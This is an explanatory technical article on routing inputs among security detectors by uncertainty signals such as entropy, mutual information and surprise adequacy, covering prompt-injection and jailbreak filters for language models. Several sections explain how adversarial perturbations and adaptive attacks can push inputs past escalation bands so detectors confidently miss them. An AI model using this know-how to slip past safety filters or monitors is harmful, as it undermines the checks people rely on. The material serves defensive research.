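# Using a Model's Uncertainty to Decide Which Detector Handles an Input

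## How a system decides which detector sees an input

Uncertainty-based routing is a way of organising the security checks a computer system runs on its inputs, which may be photographs, emails or messages to a chatbot. The system has several detectors. For each input, it computes an uncertainty signal, a number meant to rise when a model's answer is less reliable, and uses it to decide which detector examines the input or which detector's verdict counts. The signal usually measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, or how far several models disagree.

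### Detectors and their errors

A detector is a model or rule that labels an input as an attack (or as harmful) or as benign. Most detectors compute a score, often an estimated probability of attack, and compare it with a threshold that the operator has set. If the score is 0.7, the detector labels the input an attack under a threshold of 0.5 and benign under a threshold of 0.9.

A false positive is a benign input that a detector flags, and a false negative is an attack that it misses. Lowering the detector's threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and only a better detector reduces both. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, describe an extreme case from face detection. They lowered the threshold of a tiny classifier until it caught every face in a validation set, but it then also accepted 40% of the image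 regions without a face.

Operators keep several detectors partly to save computation. A rule that searches for known phrases needs almost none, while a large language model that reads and judges each message needs a great deal. Detectors also miss different attacks. In *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two existing detectors on the same collections of attacks. ProtectAI v1 was trained on prompt injection, which is text that smuggles instructions into a language model's input. NeMoGuard was trained on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its safety rules. On AdvBench, a set of 520 jailbreak prompts, NeMoGuard flagged 85.58% and ProtectAI v1 flagged 0.58%. On SafeGuard, a prompt-injection set, ProtectAI v1 flagged 40.79% and NeMoGuard flagged 21.27%. Abouzaid and colleagues describe NeMoGuard's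 recall on SafeGuard as high, which is hard to reconcile with their own table, so the AdvBench gap is safer to rely on. Either way, an operator who could tell which detector to use for each message would do better than with one detector alone.

### Inputs that someone has altered

An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker makes to an input to cause a model to err. In the best-known cases, people can't see the change. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (Li and Li, 2016) opens with an image of this kind, and the published version gives the network's confidence in each label. An image network labels a photograph as a giant panda with 99.32% confidence. After one faint alteration, it labels the photograph as a goldfish with 95.15% confidence, and after another, as a shark with 93.89%.

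Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a weighted sum to explain why such small changes can be enough. Suppose a model adds up n pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of average size m, and an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε. If all the changes push the sum in the same direction, they can shift it by up to ε·m·n. The limit ε stays fixed while n grows with the size of the image, so in a large image many invisible changes can add up to a large shift. Real networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

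Text can't be altered invisibly the way an image's pixels can, but a typing error is almost as easy to miss. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a news item about the 100th birthday of the Soweto township, which a classifier labelled World news with 57% confidence. Changing one letter, from "mood" to "mooP", made the classifier label it Sci/Tech with 95% confidence. Changing up to a tenth of the characters fooled the classifier at 90% confidence or more on over 90% of the items tried. People's median accuracy on the same task fell only from 87.49% on clean items to 85.71% on altered ones.

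An attacker usually wants the detector to produce a false negative, so the altered message has to score as benign while keeping its harmful effect on whatever the detector protects.

How hard that is depends on what the attacker knows, which researchers describe on two scales. The first concerns knowledge of the defence. The 2017 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* distinguishes a zero-knowledge adversary, who attacks the main model unaware that any detector is in place, from a perfect-knowledge adversary, who has the detector's parameters and tries to fool both the model and the detector. A third adversary, between these two, knows the detector's type and training method but does not have the trained detector.

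The other scale measures the attacker's access to the system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker has little or none and can at most submit inputs and read the returned labels or confidence scores. Gray-box attacks cover the range between. An attacker can be high on one scale and low on the other. For example, someone may hold every parameter of an image classifier without knowing that a detector guards it, while someone limited to queries may have read a full description of the defence. Access matters a good deal in practice. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that their white-box attacker did much more damage than one who could only query the classifier with random character changes.

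An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence, including its uncertainty signal and its routing. Defences should be judged against adaptive attacks because, according to NIST, the field has repeatedly published defences that look good against weak attackers and then fail against stronger ones. Li and Li ran into this problem while designing their own detector. An early version separated adversarial from normal images with more than 99% accuracy, using traces in directions of the network's internal activity that hardly affect its answer. They then realised that an attacker who knew the method could remove those traces with little effect on the answer, so they looked for other features.

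### Cascades and routers

In a cascade, detectors run in a fixed order, and a later one runs only if an earlier one's result triggers it. Passing an input to a stronger detector, or to a person, is called escalation. A detector that uses little compute processes every input, and one that uses more runs only on the inputs escalated to it. Some recent safety filters for language models work this way.

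A router, by contrast, is a separate component that picks which detector runs or which detector's verdict counts. It can do so from the input alone, before any detector has run. In *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) built such a router for a related problem outside security, choosing between a computationally demanding prediction model and a simple stand-in. Their gate is a logistic regression, a very lightweight classifier, which estimates from the input's features whether the stand-in is adequate. To train it, they had to run both models on past data, but only once.

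The gate has only a weak signal for telling safe inputs from unsafe ones. The probability that it ranked a randomly chosen safe input above a randomly chosen unsafe one was 0.57 in one setting and 0.59 in another, where guessing would give 0.5. In the first setting, the gate could still send 24% of inputs to the stand-in under a limit of 20% bad substitutions. Under the strictest definitions of "safe", it sent none.

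A router can also wait until all the detectors have run. Abouzaid and colleagues do this with three versions of the language model Llama 3 8B, each defended differently. After all three process the input, the system collects 31 numbers, including each version's uncertainty and whether the versions agree, and a small network uses them to pick the version whose answer becomes final. Waiting gives the router far more information because it can compare every detector's answer, but it saves no computation.

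The total compute is easy to calculate for a system with one lightweight and one strong detector. The lightweight detector uses c₁ units of compute per input, the strong one uses c₂, and e is the share of inputs that go to the strong one. A gate uses g units, and a selector that reads the finished outputs uses s.

| Arrangement | What runs before the decision | Average cost per input |
|---|---|---|
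| Cascade | The cheap detector | c₁ + e·c₂ |
| Router that chooses before any detector runs | The gate only | g + (1 − e)·c₁ + e·c₂ |
| Router that chooses after all have run | Both detectors | c₁ + c₂ + s |

Suppose the first detector uses c₁ = 1 unit of compute, the second uses c₂ = 50, and the cascade sends e = 10% of inputs to the second. The cascade then uses an average of 6 units per input, while running both detectors on every input uses 51 plus the selector's compute. A gate that uses 0.1 units to pick one detector also averages 6. It saves only e·c₁ by skipping the first detector on hard inputs, which is very little when c₁ is small. The share e matters much more. If it rises to 50%, the cascade's average rises to 26 units, whereas the compute for running both detectors stays the same. This gives an attacker a reason to make harmless inputs look doubtful to a cascade.

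### Where the parts came from

The oldest part of this approach is the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) then set out the best rule for rejecting and the relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

The rule compares the expected loss from answering with the loss from rejecting. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer 0 and a rejection c. If the most probable label has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the classifier should reject whenever 1 − p is greater than c. For a detector, this gives two thresholds. It labels an input "attack" when the probability of an attack is above 1 − c, "benign" when it is below c, and gives no verdict in between. With c = 0.2, the undecided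 range runs from 0.2 to 0.8. If the system sends undecided inputs to a stronger detector, this range becomes the escalation band of a cascade. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, published in 2020, points out that the exact probability doesn't matter once it has cleared a threshold, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. This makes the rule easier to implement, but it also means that an attacker only needs to get an input past the edge of the band.

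Viola and Jones made the cascade well known. Their face detector has 38 stages and over 6,000 features, yet on a difficult set of images it evaluated an average of 10 features per region, because nearly all regions of a photograph contain no face and the early stages reject most of them. The cascade does not use uncertainty. A region moves to the next stage if the current one classifies it as a face, and is rejected otherwise. The first stage has a very low threshold because later stages cannot recover a face that it rejects.

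Li and Li used the cascade to detect adversarial images. Each stage uses simple statistics from one layer of an image network to decide whether the image looks normal. If it does, the cascade labels it normal and stops. Otherwise, the image goes to the next stage, which adds statistics from the next layer. In their initial experiments, the first stage could correctly label more than 80% of normal images without accepting any adversarial ones.

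If stage i of such a cascade wrongly passes on a share fᵢ of the normal images that reach it, the whole cascade falsely flags a share equal to the product of all the fᵢ, which shrinks fast as stages are added. The share of attacks it catches shrinks in the same way, so five stages that each keep 97% of the attacks reaching them keep about 86% overall. On held-out images, Li and Li's cascade reached an average accuracy of 83.4% with AlexNet, an older and smaller network, and about 90.7% with the deeper VGG-16. Li and Li chose statistics that block the usual gradient-based attacks, which gives some protection against an informed attacker, but they did not test the cascade against one who searches by other means.

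### The assumption behind the signal

Routing by uncertainty assumes that a model is uncertain where it is wrong and that this still holds when someone chooses the input, but either assumption can fail on its own.

The first can fail even without an attacker. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule, which is optimal when the probabilities are correct, is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. A model can also have more than one reason to be unsure. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) separates ambiguity rejection, where the input could reasonably carry either label, from novelty rejection, where the input is too unlike the training data for any answer to be safe. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the labels for ambiguous inputs can still be confidently wrong about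 novel ones.

A decision rule that Li and Li wrote down shows what the attacker adds. Their classifier should answer only if

P(normal)·P(error) + P(adversarial)·e_q < e_a

where P(normal) and P(adversarial) are the chances that the input is of each kind, P(error) is the chance of a wrong answer on a normal input, e_q is the expected error on an adversarial input and e_a is the cost of abstaining. A classifier's confidence is at best an estimate of P(error). A system that routes on confidence alone has to hope that P(adversarial) rises and falls with it.

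Some designers, such as Abouzaid and colleagues, state that hope as a fact. They write that adversarial inputs induce uncertainty, and they reject an input when the entropy of the model's first predicted word is too high. The older examples give reason to doubt this. The altered letter in the Soweto story made the classifier wrong and raised its confidence from 57% to 95%. In one test by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network misclassified 89.4% of altered images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. None of these attacks was meant to defeat a router. Abouzaid and colleagues leave attacks on their whole pipeline, including the selector, to future work.

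Uddin and colleagues can guarantee, with a chosen probability, that bad substitutions stay below a set limit, even if the gate's scores are badly calibrated. The guarantee requires the inputs in use to be exchangeable with those they used to set the threshold, which roughly means drawn from the same source. An attacker who searches for inputs that the gate misjudges breaks that condition, so the guarantee no longer holds.

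## Measuring uncertainty: entropy, disagreement and surprise

How much a router can rely on its uncertainty signal depends partly on the signal. Some signals require one run of one model, while others require many runs or access to the model's internal activity. The signals also reflect different kinds of uncertainty.

### Signals from one set of probabilities

A classifier usually gives each possible label y a probability p(y), and the probabilities add up to 1. The simplest signal is the highest of them: if it is 0.6, the uncertainty is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Another is the margin, the gap between the two highest probabilities, where a small gap means more doubt. Predictive entropy uses all the probabilities:

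H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Entropy calculated with base-2 logarithms is measured in bits. It is 0 when one label has all the probability, 1 when two labels have half each, and log₂ k when k labels are equally likely.

These signals can rank inputs differently. Suppose a detector chooses between "benign", "prompt injection" and "jailbreak", and gives one message probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The maximum probability is the same for both. The first message is more uncertain by margin (0 against 0.25), but the second is more uncertain by entropy (1.5 bits against 1). A designer can also combine signals. The router in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), which handles photographs of faces, feeds the margin and six other measures to a small classifier.

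With only two labels, the three signals give the same ranking, because each depends only on how close the probability of an attack is to 0.5. For instance, Chow's undecided range from 0.2 to 0.8 contains exactly the inputs with an entropy above 0.72 bits. *AURA* (2026) describes an email filter that estimates a spam probability from the links in a message and escalates the message if the entropy of that probability is too high. The filter calculates the entropy from the spam probability itself, so an entropy threshold does nothing that a pair of probability thresholds couldn't do, although the paper presents entropy as a way to show how reliable the probability is, which the probability alone does not show.

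A language model picks each token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of many thousands. Typical entropy differs between tasks, so Abouzaid and colleagues set their thresholds for the entropy of an answer's first token between 1.62 on a fact-checking dataset and 2.04 on commonsense questions. First-token entropy also rises when a model could open the same answer with either of two phrases, even though the answer is not in doubt. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) calls predictive entropy the most widely accepted measure of its kind, but notes that earlier work found it inadequate for models that produce text token by token.

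Abouzaid and colleagues also use a language model's own stated certainty. Once the model has answered, they ask it whether it is sure and compare the probabilities of two replies:

c = p(sure) / (p(sure) + p(unsure))

This method adapts *R-Tuning* (2023). Before training, the model is tested on questions with known answers. "I am sure" is added to the examples it got right and "I am unsure" to the ones it got wrong, and the model is then trained on these examples. The score c is the probability of "sure" divided by the combined probability of "sure" and "unsure". It ignores every other reply, so if "sure" has a probability of 0.03 and "unsure" 0.01, c is 0.75 even though other replies have 96% of the probability. The labels are also based on the model's answers before training, so they may not match which questions it can answer correctly afterwards.

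### Ambiguity and ignorance

Entropy can be high because the input is ambiguous, like a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Even a perfect model would spread its probability over both labels. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Entropy can also be high because the model has not learned enough. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more training data can reduce it.

To separate the two, a system needs more than one model. Suppose the training data leave several settings w of a network's parameters plausible. Each setting gives its own probabilities, and the overall prediction is their average. The mutual information between the label and the parameters is the fall in entropy that would come from learning which setting is right. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) derives the split from this definition:

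I(y; w) = H(y) − H(y | w)

For someone who knew w, the remaining entropy would be the entropy of that one model's prediction. Since nobody knows w, H(y | w) is the average of this entropy over all the plausible settings, which is the expected entropy. Moving it to the other side gives

predictive entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

The expected entropy estimates the ambiguity in the input, and the mutual information estimates the ignorance in the model.

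If two models both give "attack" a probability of 50%, their average is 50% and the predictive entropy is 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero. If the models instead give "attack" 99% and 1%, the average and the predictive entropy stay the same, but each model's own entropy is only about 0.08 bits (−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01), so the mutual information is about 0.92 bits.

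| Pair | Probabilities of "attack" | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Opposed | 0.99 and 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Agreed | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

Predictive entropy is 1 bit for both the undecided pair and the opposed pair, so a router that uses only this measure must treat them alike, whatever its threshold.

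*Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) shows why the two cases call for different actions. Its router can use a weak model's answer, send the input to a stronger model for a fee α, or abstain for a penalty β. Using the weak model's answer incurs the irreducible loss, which even the best possible prediction would have, plus the reducible loss. Escalating to the stronger model incurs the irreducible loss plus α. Suppose the losses are in bits, the split above is accurate, α is 0.3 and β is 0.8. For the undecided pair, the total is 1 for using the answer, 1.3 for escalating and 0.8 for abstaining, so the router should abstain. For the opposed pair, the totals are 1, 0.38 and 0.8, so it should escalate.

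This calculation assumes the stronger model gives the best possible prediction, which is more than can be expected of any real detector. Peale and colleagues also found little benefit over simpler routers in some settings, and they expect an advantage only where ambiguity and ignorance don't rise and fall together.

In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) produced the same contrast with real images by blending pairs of handwritten digits in two ways. Blending the pixels gave overlaid images unlike anything in the training data. Blending the codes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and rebuilds them, gave plausible but ambiguous digits. Predictive entropy rose in both kinds of blend wherever the digit was ambiguous, while mutual information peaked for the pixel blends and stayed roughly flat for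 the autoencoder blends.

Neither mutual information nor expected entropy can be negative. Smith and Gal point out that mutual information must therefore be low whenever predictive entropy is low, so an attack that makes the average prediction confident enough suppresses both predictive entropy and mutual information as signals.

### Getting several models from a network

Nobody can run every plausible setting of a large network. In practice, systems average over M models, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) sets out:

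I ≈ H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

Here pₘ is the prediction of model m, and p̄ is the average prediction. If M is 1, or if all the models are identical, the result is always 0.

Monte Carlo dropout gets its M predictions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units, and leaving it on after training makes each pass slightly different. Smith and Gal used 20 passes, as did Ray's *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026). Both put the dropout near the end of the network, so a system can run the earlier layers once and repeat only the rest. A deep ensemble consists of separate networks trained from different random starting points. Ray trained five, which multiplies the compute needed for both training and running.

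Ray scored the ensemble by the variance of its members' probabilities instead of their mutual information. The choice may make little difference. Smith and Gal expanded the logarithms in the formula for mutual information and found that its leading term is this variance, up to a constant.

The same formula can compare detectors that do not come from one network. When all M models count equally, it gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average distance of each model's prediction from the average prediction:

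JS = (1/M) Σₘ Σ_y pₘ(y) log₂ (pₘ(y) / p̄(y))

*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) proves the general form of this equality. For two models, the divergence ranges from 0 when they agree to 1 bit when they assign probability 1 to opposite labels. Between unrelated detectors, though, a high value may reflect differences in training rather than a lack of knowledge, as with ProtectAI v1 and NeMoGuard.

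*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning" (2026)* states that mutual information has no tractable estimator for models as large as language models. Calculating it requires an average over all plausible parameter settings. An operator with three filters that use the same labels can still easily calculate the divergence between their outputs, but this is not the same as that average.

Some designs measure disagreement in one pass. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and runs a few of them on each token. *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure (2026)* combines the experts' disagreement with how strongly the model favours particular experts. The combined score had a slightly higher AUROC than other single-pass scores, at 0.668 against about 0.640. AUROC, which Uddin and colleagues also used for their gate, is the chance of ranking a random pair of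 cases correctly.

*Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) trains a network to output a distribution over possible predictions. A distribution concentrated around 50/50 represents an ambiguous input, and a flat one, in which every prediction is equally likely, represents an unfamiliar input. A formula then gives the mutual information without repeated passes through the network. Training requires examples of unfamiliar inputs, which an operator can't collect for attacks that don't exist yet.

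### Where disagreement misleads

Models can agree because they all miss the same information. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models (2026)* gives the example of a language model that ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency. Its probabilities match the actual frequencies, but it uses none of the information in the context. Several such models would agree perfectly, so their mutual information would be 0. Similarly, disagreement between attack detectors won't reveal a clue that they all miss.

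Dropout can also fail to detect when a single network's confidence is unjustified. Smith and Gal searched for regions where this happened and found a meaningless image that their network confidently classified as a 2. A small ensemble of dropout networks, trained from different starting points, removed some of these regions but not all.

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning (2022)* accepts the mathematics of the split but disputes that its parts measure what people think they do. *JUCAL* (2026) describes one objection, which is that mutual information is highest when models are certain of opposite labels, although ignorance is arguably greatest when their predictions are spread evenly over all the possibilities. An ensemble with equal numbers of models at every probability of attack from 0 to 1 has a predictive entropy of 1 bit and an expected entropy of about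 0.72, so its mutual information is only about 0.28, compared with 0.92 for the opposed pair. A flat output from Malinin and Gales's network describes exactly this even spread, so a threshold tuned on an ensemble could be far too high for their network.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms (2026)* also cites evidence that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty become almost random when inputs are substantially ambiguous. It prefers to split the variance of each label's probability:

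p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₘ(1 − pₘ) + variance of pₘ

The paper argues that this version avoids several of the theoretical faults. But the version doesn't settle how to represent complete ignorance, since the opposed pair has a variance of 0.24 and the even spread only 0.08.

The meaning of disagreement also depends on which models the system uses to answer. If an operator will deploy one model and runs the others only to check it, disagreement shows how much the answer depends on which model the operator chose. If the operator averages all the models, there is no single model to choose, and *Subjective Risk Decomposition (2026)* shows that the disagreement becomes part of the combined model's entropy. The opposed pair's combined prediction is then 50/50. A router can still use the disagreement to decide whether to escalate if it keeps the separate predictions.

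### Three meanings of surprise

In language modelling, surprisal measures how unexpected a token is given the text before it:

s = −log₂ p(token | earlier tokens)

A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Perplexity, which some filters use to look for strange passages, is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits. Entropy is the expected surprisal of the next token, computed from the model's probabilities before that token is known. If a model assigns nearly all the probability to one word, entropy is low, but surprisal is high if another word appears. Surprisal also concerns the text of the input, whereas a detector's entropy concerns its label, so the detector's entropy can be low for a plainly harmless message full of rare words and high for a fluent message that is hard to judge.

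Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes beliefs. It is the divergence of the posterior, the beliefs after the observation, from the prior, the beliefs before it:

S = Σ p(w | observation) log₂ (p(w | observation) / p(w))

If the models in the opposed pair start out equally likely to be right and a person then labels the message an attack, the model that predicted 99% becomes 99 times as likely to be right as the other. The Bayesian surprise is 0.92 bits, and a "benign" label gives the same value. With the undecided pair, neither label changes how likely each model is to be right, so the Bayesian surprise is 0. The label's surprisal is 1 bit for both pairs. A router cannot calculate Bayesian surprise for a new input because it does not have the true label yet, but it can calculate the average over the possible labels, which is the mutual information.

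Surprise adequacy compares the internal activity of a network with its activity during training. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, introduced it to help engineers choose test inputs. They record the activations, the values of the network's units, for every training example. Their likelihood version estimates how densely the training activations fill the region around a new input's activations, and takes the negative logarithm:

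LSA(x) = −log f(x)

where f is the estimated density. Their distance version finds the nearest training example a with the same predicted label as x, then the example b nearest to a with a different label:

DSA(x) = distance(x, a) / distance(a, b)

A high value means the input is far from its own class, relative to the gap between the classes. *MetaSel* (2025) lists a later variant that uses Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the fact that training activations vary more in some directions than others.

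Kim and colleagues found that inputs with higher surprise were harder to classify, and they also used surprise to detect adversarial images. When computed from all the network's units, the distance version reached an AUROC of at least 0.97 against five attacks on handwritten digits, but 0.72 to 0.93 on small colour photographs. The choice of layer made a large difference. Against one attack on the digits, the likelihood version had an AUROC of 0.99 on an early layer and 0.38 on the last hidden layer, where the altered images were less surprising than normal ones.

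In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) trained the same digit network 100 times to see how stable the scores were. Against adversarial images, the distance version averaged 0.97, while the likelihood version ranged from 0.88 to 0.96 depending on the training run. They also cut the time needed to compute distance scores for 10,000 images on a desktop computer from over two minutes to four seconds. Keeping only a third of the training examples reduced detection of adversarial images by less than 1%. These results come from one small, clean dataset, so the stability and detection figures may not carry over to larger systems.

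### Unfamiliar inputs with confident answers

An input's activations can lie far from anything in the training data while the entropy of the output is close to 0. This happens because the last layer usually computes a weighted sum of the features from the layer before. With two labels, this sum gives the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, and it grows with distance from the boundary between the labels. For example, an ordinary input with log-odds of 4 has a top-label probability of 98.2% and an entropy of 0.13 bits. An unfamiliar input three times as far from the boundary on the same side has log-odds of 12 and an entropy of about 0.0001 bits, so it gets a more confident answer than the ordinary input. Moving an input parallel to the boundary doesn't change the entropy, however far it moves.

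*Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the difference with two crescent-shaped classes and three clusters of out-of-distribution points. Mahalanobis distance in feature space detected only the cluster far from both classes, and maximum probability detected only points near the boundary. Together they detected 62.73% of the out-of-distribution points at a setting that accepts 95% of normal points. Adding two more detectors, one of each kind, raised this to 99.55%.

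Neither kind was always better on real photographs. Kaur and colleagues trained a 34-layer network and a 50-layer network on the same ten classes and tested each on four sets of unfamiliar images. At the same 95% setting, Mahalanobis distance caught more unfamiliar images than maximum probability on all four sets with the 34-layer network, but fewer on all four with the 50-layer network.

Ray's results look more favourable to distance. A system that combines Mahalanobis distance with other signals had an average AUROC of 0.948, against 0.883 for the five-network ensemble. But Ray trained the system's final stage on 5,000 images from one of the three test sources, street photos of house numbers. The ensemble had no such training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from distance itself.

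### What each signal requires

| Signal | What must run | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability, margin, predictive entropy | One pass of one model | Probabilities |
| Stated certainty | The answer, then a short second pass | Probabilities of "sure" and "unsure" |
| Expected entropy and mutual information, by dropout | About 20 passes, at least of the last layers | Probabilities, and control over dropout |
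| Expected entropy and mutual information, by ensemble | One pass of each model | Probabilities |
| Jensen-Shannon disagreement | One pass of each detector | Probabilities for the same labels |
| Token surprisal | One pass of a language model over the input | Probabilities of the input's tokens |
| Surprise adequacy | One pass, then a comparison with stored training activations | Activations |

An operator who rents a detector from another company may receive only its labels. The operator can still count how many labels from repeated passes or several detectors differ from the most common one, but the count doesn't show how strong the disagreement is. Two detectors that give "attack" probabilities of 51% and 49% split their votes one to one, just as the opposed pair does, although their mutual information is only 0.0003 bits.

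## What an adversarial perturbation does to a classifier's uncertainty

An adversarial perturbation changes a model's probabilities and therefore any uncertainty signal computed from them. A small perturbation often raises uncertainty by moving the input towards the boundary between two labels. A larger one can push the input so far past the boundary that the model is more certain of the wrong label than it was of the right one. A router that escalates only uncertain inputs would then accept the wrong answer.

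### A worked example with two labels

For a logistic classifier, let the score s be the log-odds of the correct label. The probability of that label is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The entropies below are in nats (natural logarithms). The maximum for two labels is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. The loss is −ln p. Training adjusts the model to reduce it, and many attacks alter the input to increase it.

| Score | Probability of the correct label | Label given | Entropy (nats) | Loss |
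|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.88 | Right | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | Tied | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −2 | 0.12 | Wrong | 0.37 | 2.13 |
| −4 | 0.02 | Wrong | 0.09 | 4.02 |

An attack that moves the score from +2 to the decision boundary at 0 raises the entropy from 0.37 to 0.69. Beyond the boundary, the label is wrong and the entropy falls. It returns to its clean level at −2 and drops to a quarter of that level at −4. The loss increases throughout, so an attacker maximising the loss has no reason to stop at the boundary.

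The entropy here depends only on how far the score is from zero. If the clean score is s₀ and the attack lowers it by d, the label becomes wrong once d exceeds s₀, and the entropy drops below its clean level once d exceeds 2s₀. A wrong label therefore has raised entropy only when d is between s₀ and 2s₀. In the weighted sum that Goodfellow and colleagues used, the shift is proportional to ε, the limit on each pixel's change. If some ε is just enough to change the label, any ε more than twice as large lowers the entropy below its clean level.

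The same shift can also raise the entropy of one input and lower that of another. Lowering a score of +5 by 3 gives +2, so the label stays right while the entropy rises from 0.04 to 0.37. Lowering a score of +0.5 by 3 gives −2.5, so the label becomes wrong while the entropy falls from 0.66 to 0.27. A router that escalates inputs with entropy above 0.3 would escalate the correctly classified input and accept the misclassified one.

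### Early experiments on images

The first results were encouraging. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) measured uncertainty as the variance of a network's probabilities over 50 dropout passes. They attacked images that the network had classified correctly and counted how often the attacked image had higher uncertainty than the original.

One of the attacks tested was the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), which takes many small steps in the direction that increases the loss. One version stopped as soon as the label changed, and another continued well past that point. The table gives the share of attacked images with higher uncertainty than their originals.

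| Attack | Handwritten digits | Small colour photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Gradient Sign Method (one large step) | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| BIM, stopped at the boundary | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| BIM, continued past the boundary | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (changes a few pixels a lot) | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack (searches for a small change) | 98.5% | 92.9% |

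Feinman and colleagues concluded that uncertainty generally increases under attack. Four of the five rows in their table support this, but the continued BIM failed to raise uncertainty on 96% of the colour photographs. It fooled the network no more often than the version that stopped early, as the network classified only 0.57% of these images correctly under either one. The extra steps made the average perturbation about 4.5 times as large, so the attacker avoided raising uncertainty by altering the image more.

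They also compared each attacked image with one that had random noise of the same size. The attacked digit was more uncertain than the noisy one in 99.5% of cases when BIM stopped at the boundary, but in only 35.6% when BIM continued past it. Noise has little effect because random changes mostly cancel out in the weighted sum. Coordinated changes to the 784 pixels of a digit image can shift the sum by 784εm, while random changes of the same size typically shift it by √784·εm, or 28εm.

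Feinman and colleagues also used a density estimate, which worked where uncertainty failed. Like the one in likelihood-based surprise adequacy, it compares an input's last-layer activations with those of the training examples of the predicted label. On the colour photographs, the continued BIM lowered this density for 98.8% of images. A logistic regression on uncertainty and density had an overall AUROC of 0.93 on digits, 0.86 on the colour photographs and 0.90 on house numbers. Feinman and colleagues trained it on examples of the same attacks they tested it on, which an operator facing a new attack couldn't do.

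In *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021) measured how uncertainty rises and falls as the perturbation grows. They trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits, clothing images and small colour photographs, reaching accuracies of 99.10%, 91.52% and 80.79% respectively. They then ran BIM on one sample image with increasing values of ε, using 50 dropout passes to compute entropy and separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

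All three measures rose as the attack approached the strength needed to fool the network and were near their maximum where the network began to predict the wrong label. They then fell as the network became more confident in that label. Tuna and colleagues call the range around the peak the "low confidence interval" and the range where the network is confidently wrong the "high confidence interval".

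The curve covers only one image, but the detection scores on the digit test set fit it. The AUROC for entropy against BIM fell from 0.94 at ε = 0.12 to 0.64 at ε = 0.30. Against projected gradient descent (PGD), a similar attack that starts from a random point near the image, it fell from 0.94 to 0.66. It fell much less against Carlini and Wagner's attack, from 0.96 to 0.91, and rose slightly against the one-step attack, from 0.86 to 0.88.

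On the colour photographs, the AUROC for entropy against BIM rose from 0.84 at ε = 0.02 to 0.95 at ε = 0.04. This rise may be consistent with the curve, despite seeming to contradict it, because Tuna and colleagues trained a logistic regression to separate attacked images from the rest, and such a classifier can learn that low entropy indicates an attack. This explanation fits the 4.0% that Feinman and colleagues found on the same kind of photographs, although the AUROC alone can't confirm it.

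Tuna and colleagues also added a score for how well the network's last-layer activations match the label it predicts. Against BIM on digits, this score improved from 0.77 to 0.98 as ε increased, while entropy got worse. A second network computes the score, and its training data included BIM images, so BIM was an easy test.

### The argument for mutual information

Smith and Gal hypothesize that adversarial images lie off the manifold of natural images, the small part of the space of possible images that real ones occupy. The training data provide little evidence about such images, so their mutual information should be high.

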